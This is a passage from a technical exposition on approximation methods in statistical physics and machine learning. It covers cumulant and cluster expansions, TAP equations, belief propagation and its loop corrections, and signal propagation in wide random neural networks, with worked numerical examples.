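| 2 | 0.1250 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| 4 | 0.1198 | 0.417 | 0.667 |
| 6 | 0.1201 | 0.439 | 2.089 |
| 8 | 0.1201 | 0.432 | 0.362 |
| Exact | 0.1201 | 0.434 | 1.325 |

At $x=0.5$ the second-order value is about 4% too high, and the later terms quickly shrink the error. At $x=2$ the estimates swing more and more widely around the true value as terms are added. The series converges only for $x$ below $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$, because $\cosh x$ is zero at the imaginary number $i\pi/2$ and its logarithm is infinite there. The behavior of the actual spins does not change abruptly at $x=\pi/2$.

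For two strongly coupled spins, no finite order of cumulants is enough to give the exact mean, whereas tracking cumulants up to a high enough order always gave it for the polynomial circuits considered earlier.

### Why only connected diagrams count

When there are no fields, we can also write $\ln Z$ as a sum of cumulants of the whole interaction, $V=\beta\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j$, with the spins treated as independent fair coin flips:

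$$\ln Z=N\ln2+\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{\kappa_n(V)}{n!}.$$

Expanding $\kappa_n(V)$ gives joint cumulants of products such as $s_1s_2$ and $s_3s_4$. These two products share no spin, so they are independent and their joint cumulants are zero. If we draw each coupling as a line between two spins, only connected diagrams remain. Physicists call this the linked-cluster theorem.

Three spins in a triangle show what a connected loop contributes. *Finite size effects in the Z_2 spin liquid on the kagome lattice* (2013) uses the identity

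$$e^{xs_1s_2}=\cosh x\,(1+s_1s_2\tanh x).$$

After we multiply three such factors and average over fair coin flips, the only terms left are those in which every spin appears an even number of times. With three equal couplings, this gives

$$\ln Z=\ln8+3\ln\cosh x+\ln(1+\tanh^3x).$$

At $x=0.5$ the three pairs contribute 0.360 and the loop contributes 0.094. If we reverse the sign of one coupling, the spins can no longer satisfy all three couplings at once, and the loop contributes $-0.104$ instead. The total correction to $\ln 8$ falls from 0.454 to 0.256. The second-order estimate is 0.375 in both cases, because it depends only on the squares of the couplings.

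### Cluster expansions

A cluster expansion extends this calculation to large systems and provably converges under certain conditions. It is built from polymers, which in the Ising model can be connected sets of lines in which every spin has an even number of lines, such as the triangle. Each polymer $\gamma$ has a weight $w(\gamma)$, and two polymers are incompatible if they overlap. The quantity $\Xi$ is the sum of the products of the polymers' weights over all collections of mutually compatible polymers.

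*Pirogov–Sinai Theory Beyond Lattices* (2024) gives the expansion of $\ln\Xi$ as a sum over clusters. A cluster is a list of polymers, with repeats allowed, in which the incompatibilities link all the members together. For the triangle there is only one polymer, with weight $w=\tanh^3x$, so

$$\ln\Xi=\ln(1+w)=w-\frac{w^2}2+\frac{w^3}3-\cdots$$

The second term comes from listing the same loop twice.

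In 1986 Roman Kotecký and David Preiss gave a condition that guarantees convergence. It requires a non-negative number $a(\gamma)$ for each polymer such that

$$\sum_{\gamma'\text{ incompatible with }\gamma}|w(\gamma')|\,e^{a(\gamma')}\le a(\gamma)$$

for every $\gamma$, where a polymer counts as incompatible with itself. When the polymers are sets of sites, as in *Cluster expansion methods in rigorous statistical mechanics* (2023), one can take $a(\gamma)$ proportional to the number of sites. It is then enough for the total weight of the polymers through any one site to be small, with larger polymers counting exponentially more. The size of the whole system doesn't matter.

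A slightly stronger version of the condition also limits the error from stopping the expansion early. *The number of colorings of the middle layers of the Hamming cube* (2023) states this version by multiplying each weight by another factor $e^{g(\gamma')}$ and requiring the same inequality. If $g$ grows in proportion to a polymer's size, the contribution from large clusters is exponentially small in their size. *Independent sets in the hypercube revisited* (2019) uses this kind of bound to justify dropping large clusters. Cumulant propagation has no comparable guarantee for a general circuit.

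The bound can also limit how strongly distant parts of a system depend on each other. *Stability of mixed-state phases under weak decoherence* (2025) applies it to two separated regions, because only clusters large enough to connect the regions contribute to the dependence between them.

The Kotecký–Preiss condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Cluster expansion for abstract polymer models. New bounds from an old approach* notes that for a single polymer it allows weights only up to $1/e$, or about 0.37, whereas Roland Dobrushin's later condition gives the correct limit of 1. For the triangle, the Kotecký–Preiss condition guarantees convergence up to about $x=0.90$, but the cluster series converges for every $x$. An ordinary power series in $x$ for the same triangle converges only up to about 0.83. Convergence therefore depends on the choice of expansion as well as the strength of the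 couplings.

### When the TAP equations are right

How many corrections a system needs depends on the number and size of its couplings. If all $N$ spins attract one another with couplings of size $1/N$, the reaction term shrinks as $N$ grows, and naive mean field is enough. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a disordered magnet, every pair of spins has an independent random coupling with mean 0 and variance $1/N$. The squared couplings of each spin add up to about 1, so the reaction term does not vanish as $N$ grows.

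Counting terms at zero magnetization shows why the third-order correction is negligible in this model. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs, and each contributes about $\beta^2/2N$ to $\ln Z$, for a total of $\beta^2N/4$. There are about $N^3/6$ triangles, and each contributes a term of size $\beta^3N^{-3/2}$. These terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their total has a typical size of only $0.4\beta^3$, even when $N$ is large.

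The same calculation suggests that the approximation stops working at $\beta=1$. Loops of $k$ spins together contribute a term of typical size $\beta^k/\sqrt{2k}$, which shrinks for longer loops when $\beta$ is below 1 and eventually grows when $\beta$ is above 1. Naive mean field wrongly puts the threshold at about $\beta=1/2$, because the largest eigenvalue of the coupling matrix is close to 2 and the method predicts nonzero magnetizations once $2\beta$ exceeds 1. With the reaction term, small magnetizations could grow only if $2\beta$ exceeded $1+\beta^2$, which never happens, although the two sides are equal only at $\beta=1$.

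When the spins are magnetized, the condition for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model becomes

$$\beta^2\,\frac1N\sum_i(1-m_i^2)^2<1.$$

Plefka (2020) calls this criterion generally accepted and gives a second one that remains controversial. *TAP variational formula for 2-spin models with general interaction matrix and marginality* (2026) explains the analogous condition for a related class of models. This condition requires the system left after removing the magnetization to be at or above its critical temperature.

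The 1977 paper, reprinted as *Solution of 'solvable model of a spin glass'* (Anderson, Thouless and Palmer, 2005), called the method "probably exact" when every spin interacts with every other. Proofs now cover much of the high-temperature range. *Potential Hessian Ascent III* (2026) cites proofs that the TAP magnetizations are accurate at high temperature. It also cites proofs for the covariances, for models without an external field and for sufficiently high temperatures.

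*Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses* (2026) explains that one expects many TAP solutions at low temperature, reflecting many possible states of the magnet. An average over the whole distribution needs the right weight for each state, and a single solution doesn't supply those weights. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's 1975 solution of their own model fails more visibly at low temperature, where it can predict a negative entropy, which is impossible for spins with discrete values.

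TAP can also fail when each spin has only a few strong couplings. *Large connectivity expansion of Ising Spin Glasses on random graphs* (2026) studies networks in which each spin has a limited number of neighbors. Corrections to the fully connected theory work when $\beta^2/b$ is small, where $b$ is the number of further branches at each spin, but they fail at general temperatures. The paper instead expands in $1/b$ without assuming that $\beta^2/b$ is small.

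### Recent extensions

Other couplings need more terms of Plefka's series. For random couplings whose distribution has no preferred direction, Maillard and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that only simple loops contribute when $N$ is large, though these loops can have any length. They checked the required cancellations up to fourth order. Kühn (2025), in *Diagrammatics of free energies with fixed variance for high-dimensional data*, completed the argument by fixing each variable's variance as well as its mean. This cancels, at every order, the diagrams made of several loops joined at a single point. Kühn does not address whether the series converges, so the remaining terms may not have a finite sum.

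*Dynamical Variational Theory of Stochastic Reaction Networks* (2026) extends Plefka's approach to chemical reactions, where dropping the higher cumulants gave negative variances. It sums selected corrections beyond second order.

The version closest to a neural network is in *A unifying framework for mean-field theories of asymmetric kinetic Ising systems* (2020). Here each spin's new value depends on the spins at the previous time step, much as one layer of a network depends on the layer before. The method uses the magnetizations at one step to estimate the magnetizations and correlations at the next. With $\beta$ absorbed into the fields and couplings, its second-order rule is

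$$m_{i,t}=\tanh\Big(h_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}m_{j,t-1}-m_{i,t}\sum_jJ_{ij}^2(1-m_{j,t-1}^2)\Big).$$

This looks like the TAP equation, but here the last term corrects for the curvature of tanh. It can't represent a spin's influence returning from its neighbors, because signals travel only forward within a single step. If a spin's input has mean $M$ and a small variance $V$, the average of the tanh is about $\tanh M-Vm(1-m^2)$, where $m=\tanh M$, and subtracting $Vm$ inside the tanh has the same effect. Naive mean field omits this correction because it replaces the input with its mean before applying the tanh.

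## Belief propagation and the cost of loops

The TAP equations subtract a spin's own influence after it has come back from the neighbors. Belief propagation leaves out that returning influence from the start, because the message a variable sends to a neighbor excludes whatever that neighbor has just sent to it. The method is exact on a tree. If the graph has loops, a variable's influence can still return to it around a loop, and this causes all of the method's errors.

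In *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms* (2004), Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss note that people in different fields have independently invented nearly the same algorithm many times, for tasks such as decoding error-correcting codes and tracking noisy signals. The description below follows their paper.

### Messages on a factor graph

Suppose that a joint distribution is a product of factors, each of which depends on only a few variables:

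$$p(x)=\frac1Z\prod_af_a(x_a).$$

In the Ising model, each coupling contributes a factor $e^{\beta J_{ij}s_is_j}$ and each field contributes a factor that depends on one spin. A factor graph has one node for every variable and one for every factor, and each factor is joined to the variables it depends on.

A message is a list of numbers, one for each value that a variable can take. Variables and factors send messages to each other by the rules

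$$n_{i\to a}(x_i)=\prod_{c\ne a}m_{c\to i}(x_i),\qquad m_{a\to i}(x_i)=\sum_{x_a\setminus x_i}f_a(x_a)\prod_{j\ne i}n_{j\to a}(x_j).$$

A variable's message to a factor is the product of the messages the variable receives from its other factors. A factor's message to a variable is the factor's value times the messages from its other variables, summed over the values of those variables. We start with every message equal to 1 and repeat the updates until the messages stop changing. The estimated distribution of a variable, called its belief, is then the product of all the messages it receives, scaled to add up to 1.

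Suppose we observe $s_3=+1$ in a chain of three spins with no fields and a coupling strength of $K=\beta J=1$ between neighbors. The message from $s_3$ gives $s_2$ an average of $\tanh1=0.762$. The message from $s_2$ then gives $s_1$ an average of $0.762^2=0.580$, and both averages are exact.

Belief propagation is exact on a tree because removing a variable leaves separate branches that share no variables. Multiplying the messages from these branches is therefore correct for the same reason that the independence rules are correct for a circuit without fan-out.

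### Running backward as well as forward

Cumulant propagation goes only from a circuit's inputs to its output, and it estimates averages without using any observations. Belief propagation can also work backward from an observation. For example, if an AND gate has two fair bits as inputs and we see an output of 0, the message from the gate correctly gives each input a 1/3 probability of being 1.

When a circuit has no observed outputs, the backward messages contain no information. A gate produces some output whatever value an input has, so the sum in the factor's rule is the same for 0 and for 1. Only the forward messages matter, and they follow the independence rules for signal probabilities, so belief propagation is the same as mean propagation.

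### The Bethe free energy

On a tree, the joint distribution is a ratio of smaller ones,

$$p(x)=\frac{\prod_ap_a(x_a)}{\prod_ip_i(x_i)^{d_i-1}},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of factors attached to variable $i$. The denominator makes up for counting each variable once per factor. Hans Bethe's approximation, from 1935, uses the entropy implied by this formula even when the graph has loops. With $b_a$ and $b_i$ for the beliefs about factors and single variables, the Bethe free energy is

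$$F=\sum_a\sum_{x_a}b_a(x_a)\ln\frac{b_a(x_a)}{f_a(x_a)}-\sum_i(d_i-1)\sum_{x_i}b_i(x_i)\ln b_i(x_i),$$

and its value at a solution is an estimate of $-\ln Z$.

Yedidia and colleagues proved that the fixed points of belief propagation with positive beliefs are exactly the points inside the allowed region where the constrained Bethe free energy is stationary. The algorithm doesn't steadily lower the free energy to reach them. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) explains that each message update sets one partial derivative to zero while holding the other variables fixed. The beliefs may be inconsistent with each other until the algorithm converges, which it may never do. Other algorithms minimize the free energy directly and are slower but certain to converge.

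Belief propagation can also have several fixed points on a single graph. For four spins, all coupled to one another with equal positive strength $K$, it has one fixed point up to $K=0.549$. Above that, the correct fixed point, which has zero magnetization, becomes unstable and two magnetized ones appear. Naive mean field fails in the same way at a weaker coupling, $K=1/3$.

### Three spins in a ring

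We can join the ends of the three-spin chain to form a ring, so that every pair has coupling strength $K=1$, and drop the observation. Each trip around the ring multiplies any initial bias in a message by $t^3=0.442$, where $t=\tanh1=0.762$, so the messages settle at neutral values. The belief about a pair of neighbors then depends only on their own coupling, and their estimated correlation is $t=0.762$.

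But each pair is also connected through the third spin. Adding that route gives the true correlation,

$$\frac{t+t^2}{1+t^3}=0.931.$$

The estimated partition function is $8\cosh^3 1=29.4$. The true value is larger by a factor of $1+t^3=1.44$, which is the loop term from the linked-cluster calculation for a triangle.

| Method | Magnetization | Neighbor correlation | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive mean field | $\pm0.957$ | 0.917 | 21.3 |
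| Belief propagation | 0 | 0.762 | 29.4 |
| Exact | 0 | 0.931 | 42.4 |

Naive mean field comes closer on the correlation, but only because it has wrongly settled on one direction for all three spins.

For a ring of $n$ spins, the factor is $1+t^n$. At the same coupling strength, the true $Z$ is about 6.6% higher than the estimate for ten spins and 0.4% higher for twenty. This is why belief propagation works well on graphs whose loops are all long, such as those of many error-correcting codes. In *Correctness of Belief Propagation in Gaussian Graphical Models of Arbitrary Topology*, Weiss and Freeman (1999) call turbo codes perhaps the most dramatic success. The turbo decoder is belief propagation on a graph with loops, and it comes close to the theoretical limit on reliable communication.

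On a ring with conflicting couplings, belief propagation can produce beliefs that no probability distribution could have. In an example that Yedidia and colleagues give, the couplings favor agreement between spins 1 and 2 and between spins 1 and 3, but disagreement between spins 2 and 3. Each coupling has $t=0.6$, and belief propagation gives each one an 80% chance of being satisfied. Every configuration violates at least one coupling, so the three chances of violation should add up to at least 100%, but they add up to only 60%. The beliefs also imply that the average of $(s_1-s_2-s_3)^2$ is $-0.6$, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. The true correlations have size 0.306 rather than 0.6. The estimate of $Z$ is too high by a factor of 1.28 here, whereas naive mean field never overestimates $Z$.

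### Larger regions

In 1951 Ryoichi Kikuchi extended Bethe's approximation from single couplings to larger regions. His method adds up the free energies of overlapping regions and corrects for anything counted more than once. On a square lattice, for example, it can add the free energies of all the two-by-two blocks, subtract those of the links that two blocks share, and add back those of the single spins, so that each spin and coupling counts exactly once. Generalized belief propagation finds the solution by passing messages between regions instead of between single nodes.

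For the ferromagnetic Ising model on this lattice, the magnetization appears at a critical temperature of 2.27, in units of $J$. Naive mean field predicts 4.0, the Bethe approximation 2.89 and Kikuchi's two-by-two blocks 2.43.

Yedidia and colleagues also tested ten-by-ten lattices with random couplings and weak random fields, which they chose because they are hard for ordinary belief propagation. It usually failed to converge, while the generalized version converged to accurate answers in all of the dozens of samples. On a lattice where the ordinary version did converge, it tended to get the direction of each spin right but overestimate the strength of its magnetization.

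Larger regions don't always improve the approximation. Suppose a model has a coupling for every pair of $N$ spins, and take every group of three spins as a region. If the couplings are all zero, the correct distribution is uniform, with an entropy of $N\ln2$. For six spins this is $6\ln2$, but the approximation assigns an entropy of $11\ln2$ to a distribution in which all six spins always agree, whose true entropy is only $\ln2$. Minimizing the approximate free energy therefore favors perfect agreement over the correct distribution. Yedidia and colleagues knew of no automatic way to choose good regions for an arbitrary graph.

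The computation also grows exponentially with the size of the regions. If a graph has only long loops, a region must be very large to contain one.

### Correcting for loops directly

*How to Compute Loop Corrections to Bethe Approximation*, by Montanari and Rizzo, describes the error in terms of cumulants. The Bethe approximation assumes that removing a spin leaves its neighbors independent, so their joint cumulants are zero. This is true on a tree. In the three-spin ring, the two remaining spins are still coupled, with a covariance of 0.762. Including that covariance when we restore the spin changes the estimated neighbor correlation from $t$ to $(t+t\cdot t)/(1+t^2\cdot t)$, which is exact.

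Montanari and Rizzo show that a version of this correction, which keeps only the covariances between neighbors, is exact for any graph with a single loop. For graphs with more loops, the missing cumulants can be estimated by applying the method recursively to the system with a spin removed. If each spin has a limited number of neighbors, each further level of recursion accounts for one more independent loop and multiplies the computation by about the number of spins.

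The loop series corrects the partition function instead. Chertkov and Chernyak, in *Loop series for discrete statistical models on graphs*, proved that

$$Z=Z_{\rm BP}\Big(1+\sum_Cr(C)\Big),$$

where $C$ runs over all the parts of the factor graph that have no loose ends. These include single loops, separate loops taken together, and loops that branch. Each $r(C)$ is a product of quantities that we can calculate from the beliefs. The ring has only one such part, with $r=t^3$, so a single correction gives the exact result.

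The series is finite and exact, but the number of terms can grow exponentially. One graph in Chertkov and Chernyak's paper has 14 terms with only four variables and four factors. They suggest looking for the few loops that contribute most. Gómez and Kappen (2009), in *Approximate inference on planar graphs using Loop Calculus and Belief Propagation*, found that the first term of a rearranged series can be very accurate for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines. *Statistical physics of loopy interactions* (2015) uses a simpler correction that treats loops as independent of one another, and this works better than belief propagation on random square-lattice Ising models without fields.

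### Gaussian variables: right means, wrong variances

When all the variables are jointly Gaussian, each message consists of only two numbers, which determine a mean and a variance. Weiss and Freeman showed that if belief propagation converges here, it gives the exact means for any arrangement of loops, although the variances are generally wrong.

A ring of three variables shows both results. Let the density be proportional to

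$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_ix_i^2+0.4\,(x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_1x_3)+x_1+x_2+x_3\Big).$$

Belief propagation gives each variable a mean of 5, which is correct, and a variance of 1.67, whereas the true variance is 2.14.

We can find the missing 0.48 by unrolling the ring into an endless chain $\ldots,x_1,x_2,x_3,x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots$ The messages are the same on the chain as on the ring, since each variable has the same two neighbors. The means also agree, because every copy of a variable satisfies the same equations as the original. But on the chain, the copies of $x_1$ are different variables. Their covariances with the original add up to 0.48. On the ring, these covariances are part of the variance of $x_1$, but belief propagation leaves them out.

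### Expectation propagation

Messages can become too complicated to store. A message about 20 bits needs about a million numbers, and a message about a continuous variable can be any function. Expectation propagation, which Thomas Minka introduced in 2001, replaces each result with a member of a simpler family that has the same moments. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give an example in which the method replaces a message about three variables with the product of their separate distributions.

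With a Gaussian family, the method updates one factor at a time. It removes that factor's old message, multiplies what remains by the exact factor, and calculates the mean and variance of the result. It then chooses the new message so that multiplying it by what remains gives a Gaussian with that mean and variance.

For example, suppose $x$ is standard normal and we learn it is positive. Its exact distribution then has mean 0.798 and variance 0.363. Expectation propagation keeps these two numbers but drops the skewness, so its Gaussian still puts about 9% of the probability on negative values. Covariance propagation also discards all cumulants above order 2, but it handles each gate once, while expectation propagation revisits each factor as the messages from the rest of the graph change. Revisiting factors can improve the estimate, but it doesn't remove the error from loops, and the updates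 may fail to converge.

### Approximate message passing

When every pair of spins is coupled, belief propagation needs a message for each direction of each pair, or about 100 million messages for 10,000 spins. If the couplings are all weak, the messages that a spin sends to different neighbors are nearly the same. The message from spin $j$ to spin $i$ is close to $j$'s magnetization, apart from the small part that came from $i$:

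$$m_{j\to i}\approx m_j-\beta J_{ij}(1-m_j^2)\,m_i.$$

Approximate message passing uses this formula to keep only one number per spin. Adding up the messages to spin $i$ gives the update

$$m_i^{t+1}=\tanh\Big(\beta\Big[h_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j^t-\beta m_i^{t-1}\sum_jJ_{ij}^2\big(1-(m_j^t)^2\big)\Big]\Big),$$

where $t$ now counts the rounds of updating. The last sum is TAP's reaction term. It uses the magnetization of spin $i$ from one round earlier because that is the value to which the neighbors have just responded. If the updates settle down, the result solves the TAP equations.

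This graph is full of triangles, the kind of loop that caused a large error in the three-spin ring. But when the couplings are weak and random, as in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at high temperature, the triangles' contributions mostly cancel. So belief propagation can be fairly accurate on a graph with many short loops if the coupling around each loop is weak.

### Why rejoining paths cause the same error

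The factor graph of the circuit $F=(a\text{ AND }b)\text{ OR }(a\text{ AND }c)$ has one loop, which runs from $a$ through one AND gate to the OR gate and back through the other AND gate. With nothing observed, belief propagation gives the same estimate as mean propagation, 7/16, while the true average is 3/8.

Observing $F=1$ makes messages run both ways around the loop. The observation implies $a=1$, but belief propagation gives $a=1$ a probability of only 4/5. Its partition function, which estimates the probability that $F=1$, is now 1/2. The loop series has one term, $r=-1/4$, which corrects the estimate to the exact value, $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac14)=\tfrac38$.

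A circuit's factor graph can also have a loop where no paths rejoin, for example if $a$ and $b$ both feed two gates whose outputs never meet. That loop causes errors only when someone observes one output and estimates the other, because observing it makes $a$ and $b$ dependent.

In the spin ring and in $F$, the error comes from multiplying messages at a node whose neighbors would still be dependent if we removed that node. Without the third spin, the other two are still coupled, and without the OR gate, the two AND gates still share the input $a$. Belief propagation sets the covariance between these neighbors to zero in both cases.

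## What the theory of wide random networks averages over

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, physicists draw a magnet's couplings at random and ask how a typical magnet behaves. Much of the theory of wide neural networks treats weights the same way. This theory uses means, covariances and higher cumulants, but it usually averages over random weights. A heuristic estimator instead receives the weights of one particular network and has to average over that network's inputs.

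### How signals change from layer to layer

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied networks of width $n$ whose weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_w^2/n$. Each neuron also has a bias, a constant added to its input, which they drew with variance $\sigma_b^2$.

A neuron's pre-activation is the sum it receives before applying the activation function $\phi$. If we fix the network's input and all the earlier layers, a pre-activation is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is exactly Gaussian. Its variance depends only on the average squared activation in the previous layer. In a wide layer this average is close to its expected value, which gives a recursion for the variance $q_\ell$ in layer $\ell$:

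$$q_{\ell+1}=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_\ell}\,z)^2\big]+\sigma_b^2,$$

where $z$ is standard normal.

A second recursion follows two inputs. Let $c_\ell$ be the correlation, over random weights, between a neuron's pre-activations on the two inputs. Once the variance has settled at a value $q$,

$$c_{\ell+1}=\frac1q\Big(\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt q\,u)\,\phi(\sqrt q\,v)\big]+\sigma_b^2\Big),$$

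where $u$ and $v$ are standard normal with correlation $c_\ell$. Identical inputs stay identical, so a correlation of 1 never changes. For nearly identical inputs, each layer multiplies the gap between the correlation and 1 by about

$$\chi_1=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt q\,z)^2\big].$$

Nearby inputs become more alike at every layer if $\chi_1$ is below 1, which Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase, and move apart if it is above 1, the chaotic phase. In simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, the variance often settled within 4 layers and the correlation took about 20, as the recursions predicted.

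### Critical initialization

In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues used the recursions to predict which deep networks can be trained. The correlation approaches its final value exponentially, with a characteristic depth of $\xi$ layers. In the ordered phase $\xi=-1/\ln\chi_1$, which is about 9.5 layers when $\chi_1=0.9$ and about 99.5 when $\chi_1=0.99$. It becomes infinite at the boundary between the phases, where $\chi_1=1$.

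Training adjusts the weights using gradients, which the algorithm computes backward from the output. Schoenholz and colleagues found that each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by $\chi_1$, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Their derivation treats the weights on the backward pass as independent of the same weights on the forward pass. This assumption is false, but the predictions agreed well with measurements on networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons.

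They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two sets of small images, and found that training worked up to a depth of about $6\xi$. By that depth the difference has shrunk by a factor of about 400. They had no explanation for the factor of 6. The theory also predicts that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, removes the critical point. In their experiments, dropping only 1% of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

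Their analysis covered only fully connected networks with bounded activation functions, which excludes ReLU. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) reports that researchers had since extended it to convolutional, recurrent and residual networks. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares the boundary between order and chaos to transitions in physics where a system can enter a state that it never leaves. In a network, two signals reach that state when they become identical.

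### Two inputs in a ReLU network

For ReLU, the critical choice is $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $\sigma_b=0$, the same weight variance of $2/n$ that Wu and colleagues use. The variance then stays the same from layer to layer, whatever its starting value, and the correlation recursion has a closed form:

$$c_{\ell+1}=\frac1\pi\Big(\sqrt{1-c_\ell^2}+c_\ell\,(\pi-\arccos c_\ell)\Big).$$

Two orthogonal inputs start with a correlation of 0. One ReLU layer raises it to $1/\pi=0.318$, because activations that are never negative have a positive average product even when they are independent. The next three layers raise it to 0.494, 0.605 and 0.681. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) shows that the gap between the correlation and 1 eventually shrinks like $1/\ell^2$. This decay is slower than exponential because $\chi_1$ is exactly 1.

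### Fixed weights or random weights

The recursions give a weight-ensemble average, which physicists call annealed. They hold the inputs fixed and average over every network the random draw could produce. An estimator needs a fixed-weight average, which Wu and colleagues call quenched, taken over the inputs to one particular network. The two can differ greatly. For any fixed input, the output of a random network without biases averages exactly 0 over the draw, because the last layer's weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. A particular network's average over its inputs is usually not 0.

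The correlation between two inputs links the two averages. Let $m(\theta)$ be the mean of one output for a network with weights $\theta$, and draw two independent inputs $x$ and $x'$. With the weights fixed, the two outputs are independent, so the average of their product is $m(\theta)^2$. Averaging over the weights as well gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[m(\theta)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[M_\theta(x)\,M_\theta(x')\big]\Big].$$

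The inner average is the covariance that the recursion computes. When $n$ is large, two independent Gaussian inputs with $n$ coordinates are nearly orthogonal, since the cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, so we can start the recursion at correlation 0. If the output variance is $q$ and the final correlation is $c$, the square of the mean output averages about $qc$, and the variance over inputs is about $q(1-c)$.

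With standard normal inputs and weights of variance $2/n$, $q$ is 2. The table gives results for very wide ReLU networks. The last column, $qc$ divided by $q(1-c)$, is the variance-normalized error of always answering 0.

| Hidden layers | Correlation | Typical size of mean output | Typical spread over inputs | Error of answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
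| 3 | 0.605 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 0.681 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 2.13 |

A single random run has an error of 1, so with three or more hidden layers, answering 0 is worse than running the network once.

The recursion gives the typical size of the mean output but not its value for a particular network. Reversing the sign of every weight in the last layer produces an equally likely network whose mean output has the opposite sign. The best estimate from the weight distribution alone is therefore 0.

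The weights themselves contain the missing information. With one hidden layer, if $w_j$ is the output weight of neuron $j$ and $W_j$ is the vector of its input weights, the mean output is exactly

$$m(\theta)=\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_jw_j\,\lVert W_j\rVert.$$

In a wide network every $\lVert W_j\rVert$ is close to $\sqrt2$, so the mean is about 0.56 times the sum of the output weights. That sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, which gives the mean its typical size of 0.80 in the table, but we need the actual weights to know whether the sum is, say, $+1$ or $-1$.

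Some weight-ensemble averages do describe individual networks. An average over all the neurons in a layer hardly varies between wide networks, which is why the simulations by Poole and colleagues matched their theory. For the same reason, if we square the mean of each of the $n$ outputs of a single wide network with four hidden layers, the average of these squares should be close to $2\times0.681=1.36$.

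### Finite width and the depth-to-width ratio

If the depth stays fixed while the width goes to infinity, the outputs on any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian over the random weights, with covariances given by the recursions. A random function whose outputs are jointly Gaussian in this way is called a Gaussian process. Hanin proves this limit, which others had already obtained in several forms, and studies what changes when the width is finite.

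With the earlier layers fixed, a ReLU network's pre-activations in the next layer are still exactly Gaussian for one input. Their variance is

$$S=\frac2n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)^2,$$

where the $z_j$ are the pre-activations in the current layer. At finite width $S$ differs from one network to another. Averaging over networks then mixes Gaussians of different variances, which gives a distribution with a positive fourth cumulant. It also makes neurons in the same layer dependent, because they all share the same $S$.

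Each ReLU layer adds about $5/n$ to the relative variance of $S$, so after $L$ layers it is about $5L/n$. For four layers of width 256 this is 0.078, so $S$ typically varies by about 28% between networks. For tanh and similar functions at their critical initialization, the relative variance is about $2L/(3n)$. Hanin shows more generally that, at fixed depth, the cumulants of order $2k$ shrink at least as fast as $1/n^{k-1}$ and the odd cumulants are zero. For the tanh class, he proves that the cumulants of orders 4, 6 and 8, divided by the corresponding power of the variance, grow like $(L/n)^{k-1}$. He conjectures the same for all higher even orders and for other activation functions at criticality.

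These cumulants describe how values on fixed inputs vary between networks, whereas cumulant propagation tracks how values in a single network vary between inputs. But the depth-to-width ratio $L/n$ also appears in the error that Wu and colleagues conjecture for their layer algorithm.

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, based on research with Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) distinguish three cases by the size of $L/n$. When $L/n$ is close to 0, the Gaussian limit is a reasonable description. When it is small but not negligible, the description is accurate once a first correction of order $1/n$ is added, and they place most practical networks in this case. When it is much larger than 1, networks drawn in the same way differ too much for any simple description to cover them all.

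For example, when the width and depth of a ReLU network grow together, Hanin's formulas imply that $S$ is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is Gaussian. Its average over networks stays constant, but its median falls to $e^{-2.5L/n}$ times that average. When the depth equals the width, the median is only about 8% of the average, and a few networks with very large activations account for most of the average.

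The Gaussian limit also fails to describe how networks learn. Roberts and Yaida show that training an infinitely wide network of this kind leaves its hidden layers' representations of the inputs unchanged, whereas real networks learn new ones. Work on finite-width corrections continues in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026), which compares infinitely wide networks to a physical theory without interactions and finite-width networks to one with interactions.

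### Why covariances between neurons are about $1/\sqrt n$

Over random weights, the covariance between two different neurons in a layer is exactly 0. Over random inputs to one fixed network, it usually isn't. In the first layer, the covariance between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)=\sum_{k=1}^nW_{ik}W_{jk}.$$

If the weights have variance $2/n$, this is a sum of $n$ independent terms with mean 0 and variance $4/n^2$. Its typical size is therefore $2/\sqrt n$. Each neuron's own variance is about 2, so the typical correlation is $1/\sqrt n$, or 1/16 at width 256.

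In later layers, the covariance between two neurons is a weighted sum of all the variances and covariances in the previous layer. The $n$ variances are each of order 1. There are about $n^2$ covariances, each with a square of order $1/n$, so together they contribute about as much as the variances. The new covariances are again of order $1/\sqrt n$, but larger than they would be if the previous layer's neurons were uncorrelated. In a network without activation functions, each layer adds about $1/n$ to the typical squared correlation, which reaches about $L/n$ after $L$ layers as long as $L/n$ is small. ReLU changes the constants. A method that drops all the covariances misses this growth with depth, even though each covariance is small.

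### Activation functions with zero mean

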